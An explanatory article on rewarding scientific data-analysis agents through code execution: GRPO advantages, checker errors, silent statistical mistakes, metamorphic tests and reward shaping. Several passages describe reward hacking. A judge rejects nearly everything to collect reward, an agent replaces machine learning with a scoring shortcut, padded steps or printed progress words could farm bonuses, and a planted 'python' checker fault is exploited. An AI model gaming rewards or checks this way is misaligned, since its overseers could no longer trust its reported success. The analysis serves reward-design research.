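# Running generated analysis code to produce training rewards for scientific AI agents

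## How running an agent's code becomes a reward

A data-analysis agent is a large language model that answers questions about data by repeatedly writing code, running it and reading the output. The data may be a spreadsheet, a database or measurements from a gene sequencer. Developers improve these agents partly through reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and is adjusted to make behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely.

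A computer can produce the reward for code by running it and checking the result, so a person doesn't have to read every attempt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits rewards that a machine can check with substantial gains in mathematics and programming. The same approach seems to fit scientific data analysis, which also runs on code, although an analysis can finish without an error message and still give a scientifically wrong result.

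### One rollout, from question to answer

*Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training task as a question, a data file, an optional description of the file, and an answer that the agent does not see. The agent reasons in words, writes Python or SQL (the standard language for querying databases), reads what the code printed, and repeats. Each pass through this loop is called a step, and a complete attempt at the task is a rollout. A rollout ends when the agent commits to an answer or reaches a limit, which Qiao and colleagues set at ten steps.

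In many systems the code runs in a persistent kernel, a Python process that stays alive between steps, so a table loaded in the first step is still in memory in the fourth. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford course project on agents for biological data, uses such a kernel. After each step the agent receives only the printed output, cut to a maximum length, and any error line, not the full state of the kernel. *Jupiter* (2025) treats an analysis as a notebook, a document made of code cells, and records the reasoning, code and output of each cell. Qiao and colleagues instead store the earlier code and run it again before each new piece, which recreates the earlier variables without keeping them in memory between steps.

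An invented rollout illustrates the loop. The agent is asked how many genes differ in activity between treated and untreated cells, and is given a file with measurements for 20,000 genes. In step one, it loads the file and tries to read a column called "condition", which doesn't exist, so Python raises a KeyError. In step two, it prints the column names, finds one called "group" and uses it to split the samples correctly. In step three, it runs a statistical test on every gene and stores the 20,000 p-values. In step four, it counts the p-values below 0.05, saves the matching genes to a file and prints the total. The code exits normally, and the agent's final answer is that 1,012 genes differ.

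Now suppose that the treatment did nothing, so that no gene truly differs and the right answer is zero.

### Silent errors and grounding errors

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. With a cut-off of 0.05, one gene in twenty passes by chance. HDS Sandbox's *DESeq2*, a lesson on analysing gene activity, gives the example of 20,000 genes tested at 0.05, which produces about 1,000 false discoveries. The activity of different genes often rises and falls together, which makes the count vary more between datasets, but the average stays at 1,000.

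The analysis should correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by that number, so a gene in this example needs an original p-value below 0.0000025 to count as significant. On data with no real differences, the corrected analysis would report no genes in at least 95 datasets out of 100. Because this correction misses many real differences, biologists usually prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported genes. At a limit of 5%, a list of 500 genes should contain about 25 false ones. Either correction takes a line or two of code. The agent left it out, and its code still runs without an error.

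A silent error gives a wrong result without raising an error message. The term comes from *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a judge for data-analysis agents. In one non-statistical example, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a deforestation map and saved the image, but the zone was missing from the image. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a benchmark built on Eurostat data, uses a narrower definition that makes silent errors easier to count. It counts only code that runs and produces output in the required format but gets the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values or unit wrong.

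Uncorrected tests can be a problem even with far fewer than 20,000 genes. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines whether coding agents correct for the number of analyses they tried on datasets that contain no real effect. One analysis that an agent selected had a p-value of 0.027, which looks publishable. That value had to be corrected for 26 tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to about 0.70, which is no evidence of an effect.

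The KeyError in step one is a different kind of mistake, which Qiu and colleagues call a grounding error. Grounding errors are visible and usually recoverable mistakes about the data or the files, such as a wrong column name or path. The agent could not have known the column name before looking at the data. The error message prompted it to look, and it fixed the mistake in step two.

So error messages are a poor guide to this rollout's quality. A reward that subtracted points for each error would penalise step one, which did no harm, and miss step four, which ruined the answer. A grounding error can also turn into a silent one. If the agent had reacted to the KeyError by choosing a column called "batch", which records the day each sample was processed, the code would have run without an error and compared the wrong groups.

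### Where the reward attaches, and what training does with it

An outcome reward is a single number for the final result of a rollout, while a process reward is for an individual step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), allows for both in its general description of agent training, with one reward for completing the task, others for progress along the way, and zero everywhere else.

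Qiao and colleagues use an outcome reward. A correct answer gets between 0.5 and 1, with the full point for short answers and less for long ones, because an agent might otherwise pad its answer with text that happens to include the right words. A wrong answer gets 0 if it follows the required format and −0.1 if it doesn't. The gene rollout gets 0 under this scheme, and that score applies to all four steps, even though step two was sound. A process reward could score step two high and step four low, if there is a way to tell good steps from bad ones. Qiu and colleagues combined the two types in their training runs, giving equal weight to the outcome and the average step score.

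A reward has to be judged against the difficulty of the task, because half a point may be excellent on a hard question but poor on an easy one. One older solution is to train a second model to predict how well an attempt should go, then compare the actual reward with the prediction. Yang and colleagues note that this second model is often about as large as the agent. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the need for it by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. Qiu and colleagues used groups of four, and Ma used groups of six.

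Here is one such group on the gene question, again invented, with two possible rewards side by side.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward if the answer must be right | Reward if the code must only run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrected the p-values, answered 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Made no correction, answered 1,012 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Hit repeated errors, never answered | 0 | 0 |
| D | Corrected the p-values, answered 0 | 1 | 1 |
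| Group average | | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the reward requires a right answer, A and D score above the average and B and C below it, so training makes the text of A and D more probable and the text of B and C less probable. When the reward requires only that the code run, A, B and D all score a quarter of a point above the average, so training reinforces the uncorrected analysis as strongly as the corrected ones. The agent learns to avoid crashes like C's from this second reward, but it learns nothing about statistics.

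The adjustment applies only to text the agent wrote, not to the output Python returned. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that group, because no rollout is above or below the average. For example, if all four agents had forgotten the correction, neither reward in the table would have trained them to include it. Qiao and colleagues, who train with a close variant of GRPO, exclude groups with all wrong or all right answers from the reinforcement-learning update.

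### From programming contests to data analysis

Rewarding a model for working code predates data-analysis agents. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Salesforce to write short programs. Each program received a reward of −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it compiled but crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed every test.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained models from Meta's Llama family to solve programming contest problems in up to three attempts instead of just one. After a failed attempt, the model received the results of a small set of public tests, including any error messages. The reward came from a fuller set of tests that included private ones: +1 for passing everything, −1 for failing anything, and −0.2 for a response without valid code.

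Gehring and colleagues kept the test sets apart because a model that sees the expected outputs in its feedback could copy them into its next program instead of solving the problem, and because a small public set is quicker to run. On the test problems of CodeContests, a collection from programming competitions, training raised the larger model's solve rate within three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the smaller model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. When the researchers replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less reliably, which is good evidence that they were using the content of the feedback and not merely trying again.

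Questions about a new dataset don't come with tests written by problem setters, as contest problems do, so the 2025 and 2026 papers that applied rewards from running code to data analysis needed substitutes for those tests.

### The ladder of execution checks

An execution check is any test whose result comes from running code. The checks used for data analysis can be roughly ordered so that each requires more of the rollout, and more preparation from the people who set the task, than the one before it.

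**Checking that the code ran** requires no knowledge of the task. This check catches crashes and timeouts, but the gene rollout passes it, and so does an analysis of only half the samples. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of large computational-biology tasks, lists incomplete data as a failure type and includes reduced analyses that ran successfully under it.

**The code produced the expected file.** A program can check the file's name, location, columns and data types. The gene rollout passes this check too, since its list of 1,012 genes is well formed. A format check alone would also accept placeholder output, another of the BixBench3 failure types, where the agent fills the file with dummy or made-up values instead of results from the real data.

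**The output passed tests or matched a reference answer.** A reference answer is a result known in advance. Ma got one by running a fixed, standard pipeline on public gene data and keeping the resulting count. In *EnvLunch* (2026), a program first assembles and runs a series of database operations, and the result becomes the answer the agent must reach. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares the result of the agent's database query with that of a reference query. A match earns a reward of 1, part of a two-stage task can earn 0.7, and errors or empty results earn nothing.

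The gene rollout finally fails on this rung, because it answered 1,012 and the correct answer is 0. But the check caught the error only because the question's answer depends on the correction. If the task had asked which gene differs most, the analysis would have given the same answer with or without the correction, which doesn't change the ranking. And if the person who prepared the reference answer had also forgotten the correction, the check would have rewarded the mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a way to reduce both risks. The benchmark's designers simulated the data for each of its 129 biology problems, so they knew the true answers, and then tested plausible but wrong analyses to confirm that these failed. This takes far more work than writing a question and an answer.

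**The steps satisfied validity rules.** A validity rule is a programmed check that a step follows sound method. Ma wrote six for gene data. They check whether the agent normalised the measurements (put samples on a common scale), ran an unsuitable test on raw counts, used a test that fitted the state of the data, corrected for multiple tests, let information leak from test data into training data, and gave a final answer whose numbers appear in the computed output. Ma's system inspects the variables in the kernel after every code step, so a rule can examine the data itself instead of relying on the wording of the code. The rule on multiple tests gives zero to a rollout that ran tests but never corrected the results. It would catch the gene error without a reference answer.

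Rules catch only the mistakes that someone foresaw. For example, an agent that swapped the labels of two samples and then corrected its p-values properly would satisfy the rule on multiple tests. Rules are also harder to write than to list, and Ma describes the one on leakage as little more than a stub. The top two rungs are not strictly in order, because a rollout can reach the reference answer by an unsound method, or follow every rule and miss the answer because of a mistake that no rule covers.

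### Judges that read and judges that run code

Some results do not fit any of these checks, because the agent answers with a paragraph or the question has several defensible answers. Developers then use a learned judge, a language model that scores the agent's work. Even systems that appear to rely only on code execution may use one. Qiao and colleagues ran the agent's code at every step, but because many of the answers were descriptive, they had a small OpenAI model decide whether each final answer agreed with the reference. *Sports Agent* has a judge assess each open-ended attempt three times and uses the share of favourable verdicts as the reward.

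Most learned judges only read the record of an agent's work. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains one to predict from a programming agent's record whether the result passes its tests, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Such a judge can score work that has no tests, but its verdict is still a prediction. It could catch the missing correction in the gene rollout by reading the code. For the deforestation map, it would have had to open the image to find the gap, because the code was there and the output reported that the image had been saved.

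A code-running judge can check the agent's work before scoring it by writing a short piece of code, called a probe, and running it on the agent's data or output. For the gene question, the probe might apply the Bonferroni correction to the stored p-values and count how many genes remain significant.

A judge that can run code will not necessarily use that ability well. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes how ARBITER, a judge of program code, was trained. In its training data, 85% of the candidate programs were wrong, so a judge could collect most of the reward by rejecting nearly everything. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the training reward rose while accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. ARBITER's developers therefore changed the reward so that a correct rejection earns little unless the judge also supplies an input on which the program fails,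 and running the program confirms the failure.

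## What an execution reward can and cannot tell a learner

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) lists "zero noise" among the advantages of running code to produce a reward, because the same code gets the same reward every time, whereas human ratings vary. Roitman adds that if the tests are well written, an agent can't fool a test suite the way it might fool a learned judge.

The point about repeatability holds for a short program with fixed inputs but less well for scientific code, which may start from random numbers, add figures in a different order on different hardware, or hit a time limit on a busy machine. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls for extra safeguards against this kind of variation when a test runs a whole system from end to end. Even a perfectly repeatable reward can be wrong. If the reward requires only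 that the code run, the uncorrected count of p-values in the gene example earns the same undeserved point every time.

### What "well written" has to mean

A good test must reject every wrong answer the agent is likely to produce and accept every right one, which is hard even for small programming problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. In one of them, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of such programs turned out to be wrong. Rejection of right answers is a worse problem in science than in mathematics. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules recognised 86% to 93% of the right answers to mathematics problems, but only 35% to 58% of those to general-science questions.

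Formal verification comes closest to meeting Roitman's condition. A programmer writes down exactly what a program must do, and a tool proves that the program does it for every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a reward based on such proofs. Training with it raised success on unseen problems from DafnyBench, a benchmark for the verification language Dafny, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The reward still included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. A proof also shows only that the program meets the written specification. For the gene question, a tool could prove that a program multiplies every p-value by 20,000, but no proof about the program could establish that the "group" column records the treatment.

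### From a group's rewards to an update

GRPO turns the rewards of a group of rollouts into advantages, one per rollout:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one rollout in a group of six earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. Some trainers, including Ma's, don't divide by σ, which gives +0.83 and −0.17.

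If all six rewards are identical, every rᵢ equals m and every advantage is zero. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will fail all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 73.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the groups for that task then provide no learning signal, though they take as much compute to run as the others.

| Chance that one rollout earns the reward | Groups of 6 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
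|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 85.1% |
| 5% | 73.5% | 44.0% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 73.5% | 44.0% |

An average success rate makes the problem look smaller than it is, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent solves a quarter of the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 5%, but about 82% of groups of six have identical rewards. Ma's outcome-only training on long tasks lost more than a third of its updates because all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward. Larger groups help with hard tasks only if the agent sometimes solves them. Roitman recommends keeping only tasks that the current model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and repeating this selection every 500 steps as the model improves. This removes the hardest problems from training, at least at first.

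The last row of the table matters for rewards that require only a clean run. When an agent crashes 5% of the time, about 73.5% of its groups of six contain only clean runs. The reward then produces few updates at the stage when silent errors are the main problem left to fix.

### Why most clean runs can be wrong

In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts on a hard analysis task, 20 reach the right answer, and all 20 run cleanly. Of the 80 wrong rollouts, 48 (60%) also run cleanly and 32 crash. A reward for running cleanly therefore goes to 68 rollouts, of which 20 (about 29%) are correct.

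That percentage depends heavily on how hard the task is. If the agent were right 60% of the time and the same share of its wrong rollouts ran cleanly, about 71% of the rewarded rollouts would be correct. At a success rate of 5%, the figure falls to about 8%. So a clean run is weaker evidence of a correct answer on the hard tasks where training could improve the agent most.

Now suppose training removes every crash and leaves the proportions of the other rollouts unchanged. The share of clean runs rises from 68% to 100%, but accuracy rises only from 20% to 29%. Raising it further requires a reward that distinguishes clean runs with correct answers (originally 20% of rollouts) from clean runs with wrong ones (originally 48%).

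### Training on a checker that makes mistakes

Recent theory gives a more hopeful picture of imperfect checkers, and the gene example shows where it stops applying. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by two error rates. The false-positive rate, FP, is the chance that a wrong rollout earns the reward, and the false-negative rate, FN, is the chance that a right one misses it. They combine the two into a single number, called Youden's index:

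J = 1 − FP − FN

J is the average reward of a right rollout minus that of a wrong one. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rewards right and wrong rollouts equally often. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a reward given to every rollout in the group has no effect, and only this difference contributes to learning.

Rad and colleagues then derive an equation for p, the probability of a wrong answer, as training proceeds:

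dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

The learning rate η and the standard deviation σ are positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and noise slows learning without changing the final result. If J is zero, accuracy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises towards one. If every answer is wrong at the start (p = 1), the right-hand side of the equation is zero and stays zero, so training can't improve the model, however good the checker is.

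Experiments with artificial noise partly support this. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. The kind of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With clean rewards it scored 20.8. They also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions in a mathematics training run. The model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which the equation does not predict.

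Whether noise only slows learning also depends on the training set-up. Many trainers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that when this penalty is fixed, a weaker signal leads to a worse final model. The paper estimates both error rates and adjusts the rewards and their scaling to compensate, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

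For the 100 rollouts, FP is 0.6 and FN is 0, so J is 0.4 and, according to the equation, accuracy should climb towards 100%. The earlier calculation gave a ceiling of 29%. The results differ because the equation treats every wrong rollout as having the same 60% chance of a reward, whatever its mistake. In the example, a rollout that crashes never earns the reward, while one that forgets the correction always does. If we compare only corrected and uncorrected analyses, FP is 1 and J is 0, so the reward favours neither. Adjusting for average error rates can't fix this, because it would change both rewards by the same amount.

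The share of correct analyses could even fall below 29%. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of rollout earn equal rewards, their idealised version of GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever kind was most common at the start. If we treat the 48 uncorrected analyses as one kind and the 20 correct ones as another, training would concentrate on the uncorrected kind. Real language models are more complicated, because practice on one task changes their behaviour on others, but the calculation shows that equal rewards don't guarantee stable proportions.

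So the repeatability Roitman describes has a drawback as well as a benefit. A deterministic test rewards the same mistake every time, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticises the random-noise models on these grounds, since most checkers used in training follow fixed rules. In its experiments, which used wrong reference answers, two techniques meant to stabilise training did no better than ordinary GRPO. A reference answer prepared by someone who forgot the correction would be an error of this kind.

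The damage from a repeatable mistake depends on whether the agent can find and exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a checker. When any answer containing the word "python" earned a reward, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A fault that gave a reward only half the time didn't do this harm, because the agent gained too little from it. Ordinary gaps in tests can also be fairly harmless. Leaky tests for MBPP inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

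A missing correction is common from the start, and under a reward for running, it earns the reward every time. The correct analysis earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor the omission as strongly as it favors the "python" fault. I expect the omission is more likely to persist through training than to spread rapidly, but the evidence is thin. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

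*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching a checker for such faults before training begins, by feeding it many altered and deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI tested GeneBench-Pro similarly, with plausible but wrong analyses. This method finds only the faults that the test answers happen to expose.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Extra rewards for intermediate steps might help when every rollout in a group fails. Roitman's design for a research agent adds 0.1 for each successful code execution and subtracts 0.05 for each runtime error. Under this scheme, the gene rollout, with one KeyError and three clean steps, would collect 0.25 whether or not its answer was correct.

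The design is also easy to exploit. Its efficiency bonus shrinks by only 0.0015 with each extra step, so an agent could gain a net 0.0985 each time it runs a line that prints the number 1. Fifty such steps would add about 4.9 points, while the final reward's weights sum to only 1. Subtracting the group mean wouldn't prevent this, because the rollouts with the most padding would still score above average.

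Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. They start from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state of the task. For a data-analysis agent, the state is everything that has happened so far, including the contents of the kernel, and the potential might measure how much of the analysis is complete. Moving from state s to state s′ earns a bonus of:

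F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but agent trainers often set it to 1, as Ma does. The bonus is then the change in potential. Printing the number 1 does not advance the analysis, so it earns no bonus, and an agent that undoes its work loses what it gained. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such bonuses never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other bonus that depends on transitions between states can make a worse policy look best.

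In tasks that end, this guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end. Otherwise the agent would keep a bonus that depends on where it finished. Suppose a careful rollout passes through potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 before ending at 0. Its bonuses are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.6. A careless rollout that passes through 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 before ending at 0 gets +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Both totals are zero because the last bonus cancels the earlier ones.

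More generally, with γ set to 1, the bonuses of a rollout from its first state s₀ to its last state s_T add up to:

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

A potential-based bonus shifts the total reward of every rollout in a GRPO group by the same amount, because all the rollouts start from the same question and file. The group mean shifts by that amount too, and the standard deviation doesn't change. If training uses the total reward of each rollout, the advantages therefore stay the same, and a group in which every rollout failed still gives no gradient. Ma gives this cancellation as the reason for rejecting such bonuses.

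Ma's trainer doesn't use whole-rollout totals, however. It scores each step by its reward-to-go, meaning the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, and then subtracts the group's average total. The bonuses from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ), where sₜ is the state before the agent acts. The average total shifts by −Φ(s₀), as before. The advantage of step t therefore changes by:

Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₜ)

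This usually isn't zero, so the bonuses don't cancel within a single rollout. But the leftover depends only on the state in which the agent found itself, and not on what it did next. Every possible action a in that state gets the same addition, c. The average effect of that addition on the gradient is:

c Σₐ π(a|sₜ) ∇log π(a|sₜ) = c ∇ Σₐ π(a|sₜ) = c ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|sₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes as training adjusts the model. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The leftover therefore changes individual updates but not their average. This holds exactly for a plain update from fresh rollouts, but common refinements, such as dividing by the group's standard deviation or limiting the size of updates, can introduce small differences.

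The leftover can still be useful. Subtracting Φ(sₜ) makes the updates less erratic if it is a good estimate of the reward the agent will go on to earn, and more erratic if it is a poor one. GRPO removes the second model that would normally make the updates less erratic. On a task that the agent never solves, the leftover produces nonzero advantages and the trainer keeps the group, but the updates average to zero. Ma's conclusion therefore holds on average, although the bonuses do not cancel exactly in Ma's own trainer.

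Ma instead adds 0.2 times each step's quality score to the reward. This gives the learner a direction for improvement even when every final answer is wrong, but it loses the guarantee. Ten steps with perfect scores earn 2 points, so an agent may gain by adding valid but unnecessary steps. Training then depends on how good the step scores are, and someone still has to specify what makes a step or an answer right.

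### When nobody knows the right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. A programmer who writes a sorting function can check its output because they know what a sorted list looks like. Scientists often face what is called the oracle problem: they write code because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the output with. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) observes that methods built on a trusted oracle are highly precise when one exists but can't be used without one.

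There are partial substitutes. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) lists oracles that predict an exact result, check a property, relate several runs to one another or rely on human judgement. People can't judge every rollout in a large training run, so that leaves the first three, which a program can check.

When two correct methods give slightly different numbers, a program can compare them within a tolerance. The framework in *Chain of Unit-Physics* (2025), which generates scientific code under physical constraints, produced a solver whose results differed from a human expert's by 0.0031% on average, so requiring identical digits would have been unreasonable. But this comparison needs the expert's solver, and it misses any mistake that both solvers share. The tolerance can also be too loose. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference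 is 10,000 or larger. A percentage tolerance is too strict when the right answer is zero, as in the gene example, because any percentage of zero is zero.

Checking whether a quantity is conserved requires no reference answer. In a simulation of planets orbiting a star, the total energy should stay nearly constant, so a large change reveals a fault. But a simulation with the wrong mass for the star can also conserve energy. So does one in which nothing moves, and an agent trained on this check alone could learn to produce such simulations. Statistical analyses have similar but weaker constraints. For example, p-values must lie between 0 and 1, and even the uncorrected gene analysis satisfies that.

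A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. The program runs the analysis on the original and changed inputs, and neither result has to be known in advance. For the gene question, reordering the genes should leave the count the same. Doubling all the readings from one sample, as if the sequencer had read it twice as deeply, should make little difference after normalisation. Randomly shuffling which samples are labelled "treated" should usually lead a sound analysis to find few or no genes.

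The table shows the typical results of applying these checks to three flawed rollouts on the gene question, where the right answer is 0. The first normalises the data but doesn't correct the p-values. The second corrects the p-values but doesn't normalise the data, although the treated samples were sequenced more deeply. The third only prints 0.

| Check | Normalised, not corrected | Corrected, not normalised | Prints 0 |
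|---|---|---|---|
| P-values, if any, lie between 0 and 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same count after reordering genes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Similar count after doubling one sample | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Few or no genes after shuffling labels | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Matches the reference answer | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Shuffling the labels exposes the missing correction because about 1,000 genes still appear to differ. It doesn't expose the missing normalisation, since it spreads the deeply sequenced samples across both groups. Like validity rules, relations catch only the mistakes that someone foresaw. Even the rollout that did no work passes a check against the reference answer, which is a reason to train on many datasets with different answers, including some where the treatment had an effect.

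Relations can also reject good work. *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives the example of a sorting test that expects items with equal keys in a particular order, even though no order was requested for them. In the gene example, an analysis that uses random sampling may give a slightly different count after reordering, so a strict comparison would penalise a sound method. Each extra run also adds to the compute needed for training.

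*Execution-Grounded Agents* combines several of these substitutes in a method called Oracle-Guided Trajectory Search. A language model writes several candidate programs, and a fixed scientific oracle runs them and reports error messages, numerical results outside a tolerance, and violations of field-specific rules. The search then continues from the candidate with the most informative feedback.

One of its tests reproduces a 2014 machine-learning competition on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The simulated collisions in that dataset carry weights, and placeholder numbers stand for missing values. Code that ignores the weights or averages the placeholders as if they were measurements can run without an error. The oracle encodes the correct handling of both, along with the competition's official formula for measuring a discovery.

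On a separate set of 50 scientific coding tasks, the method raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-70b from 58% to 84%. This is good evidence that a model can use such feedback to repair mistakes that raise no error message. But the search happens while the model is answering and doesn't train it, so the model would still need the oracle for the next task. The pass rate also measures agreement with the oracle, so it can mislead on any point that the oracle's designers overlooked.

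The paper also compares the search with repeatedly repairing a single program. The type of failure (an error message, a wrong number or a broken rule) did not predict which approach would do better. How much the candidates' scores varied within each type was a more useful guide. GRPO likewise depends on variation in scores.

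## Training experiments that reward the final result of a run

For some tasks, unlike the gene question, running the program produces a number that measures success, such as a classifier's accuracy on unseen examples or a simulation's error relative to a trusted solution. Several research groups have used such numbers as rewards. Their designs differ mainly in how much credit they give a program that runs but doesn't fully succeed.

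### Machine-learning competitions

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with three billion parameters, on Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build a predictive model and submit its predictions for a set of test examples. They used 12 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from these competitions. The agent wrote each program in one go instead of working step by step. Half of the prompts included an earlier program for it to improve.

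The obvious reward is the score of the predictions. But a small model's programs often crash before they make any, and a program that fails to import a library then earns the same as one that fails while saving its results. Yang and colleagues used this scheme instead:

- A program that fails completely earns −10.
- A program that fails partway earns an extra 0.1 for each stage it completed. The stages are importing libraries, loading the data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data.
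- A valid submission earns its actual score, with the sign reversed in competitions where lower is better.

A program that crashes during training has completed three stages and earns −9.7. Most valid scores lie between −1 and 1, so even a poor submission beats the best failed program by more than eight points. Partial credit therefore can't outweigh the final reward, whereas the execution bonus in Roitman's design could. The scale doesn't suit every task, though. In a competition on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the untrained model averaged 11.48. Lower scores are better there, so the sign is reversed, and a valid submission with that score would earn −11.48, less than a program that does nothing.

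A second copy of Qwen2.5-3B adds print statements to the agent's code before it runs, to show how far the program gets. For example, one statement might print "loaded data" just after the loading step, and a simple text search then checks the output for those words. If the agent added the statements itself, training would reward it for printing "loaded data" whether or not it had loaded anything. Training never updates the second copy, so the reward can't change what that copy writes. The agent could in principle still print the expected words, but it would gain only a few tenths of a point.

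The researchers compared training with and without this credit on three of the tasks. Average scores rose faster with it, and fewer training runs failed to produce any valid submission.

One agent that trained on the score alone learned to write a program that used no machine learning. The competition task was to pick the phrase in each tweet that best supports the tweet's sentiment. Each answer's score was its Jaccard similarity to the right phrase, which is the number of words the two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the right phrase is "so happy today" and the program picks "so happy", the score is two thirds. The program the agent settled on contained its own copy of the Jaccard function and used it to search each test tweet for the best phrase.

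Yang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the limited feedback. A small model has difficulty loading the training data correctly, and a program that never opens the data avoids that risk. The grader scored the submission like any other because it was valid. The shortcut is a weak method for finding phrases, but it is a failure only if the purpose was to teach the agent machine learning, which the reward didn't measure.

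The table gives results for five of the 12 competitions. The trained model's result is the best from 128 programs it wrote at the end of training, averaged over three training runs. The other columns show results for models that used prompting alone, inside a program that let them try many solutions.

| Competition | Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | Trained Qwen2.5-3B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, 100 hours |
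|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet phrases (higher is better) | 0.027 | 0.596 | 0.448 | 0.283 |
| Essay scoring (higher is better) | 0.331 | 0.746 | 0.794 | 0.759 |
| Patent phrases (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.527 | 0.805 | 0.588 |
| Leaf classification (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.436 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot preferences (lower is better) | 11.48 | 1.081 | 2.211 | 1.451 |

Across all 12 tasks, the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% and GPT-4o by 24%. The paper reports that it did best on eight tasks, but the paper's table supports only seven. Both comparison models are from 2024 and several generations old, so these margins are weak evidence of how the trained model compares with current ones, and its gains over the untrained Qwen are more informative.

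These gains show that training can raise a particular score, but not whether the winning programs would do as well on fresh data, because the researchers used the score on the test data both as the reward and to rank the finished programs. On all 12 tasks, the untrained model had produced at least one valid submission in 128 attempts, so training always had something to build on. The researchers trained a separate model for each competition and did not test whether what it learned carried over to another. Training also favored programs that finished quickly, and to counter this the researchers gave slow programs more weight in the updates.

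### Differential equations

Partial differential equations describe changes in quantities such as heat or water flow across space and time. Few have exact solutions that anyone can write down, so scientists write programs called solvers that approximate the solution on a grid of points. A solver can run and return an array of the right shape even when the values in it are badly wrong.

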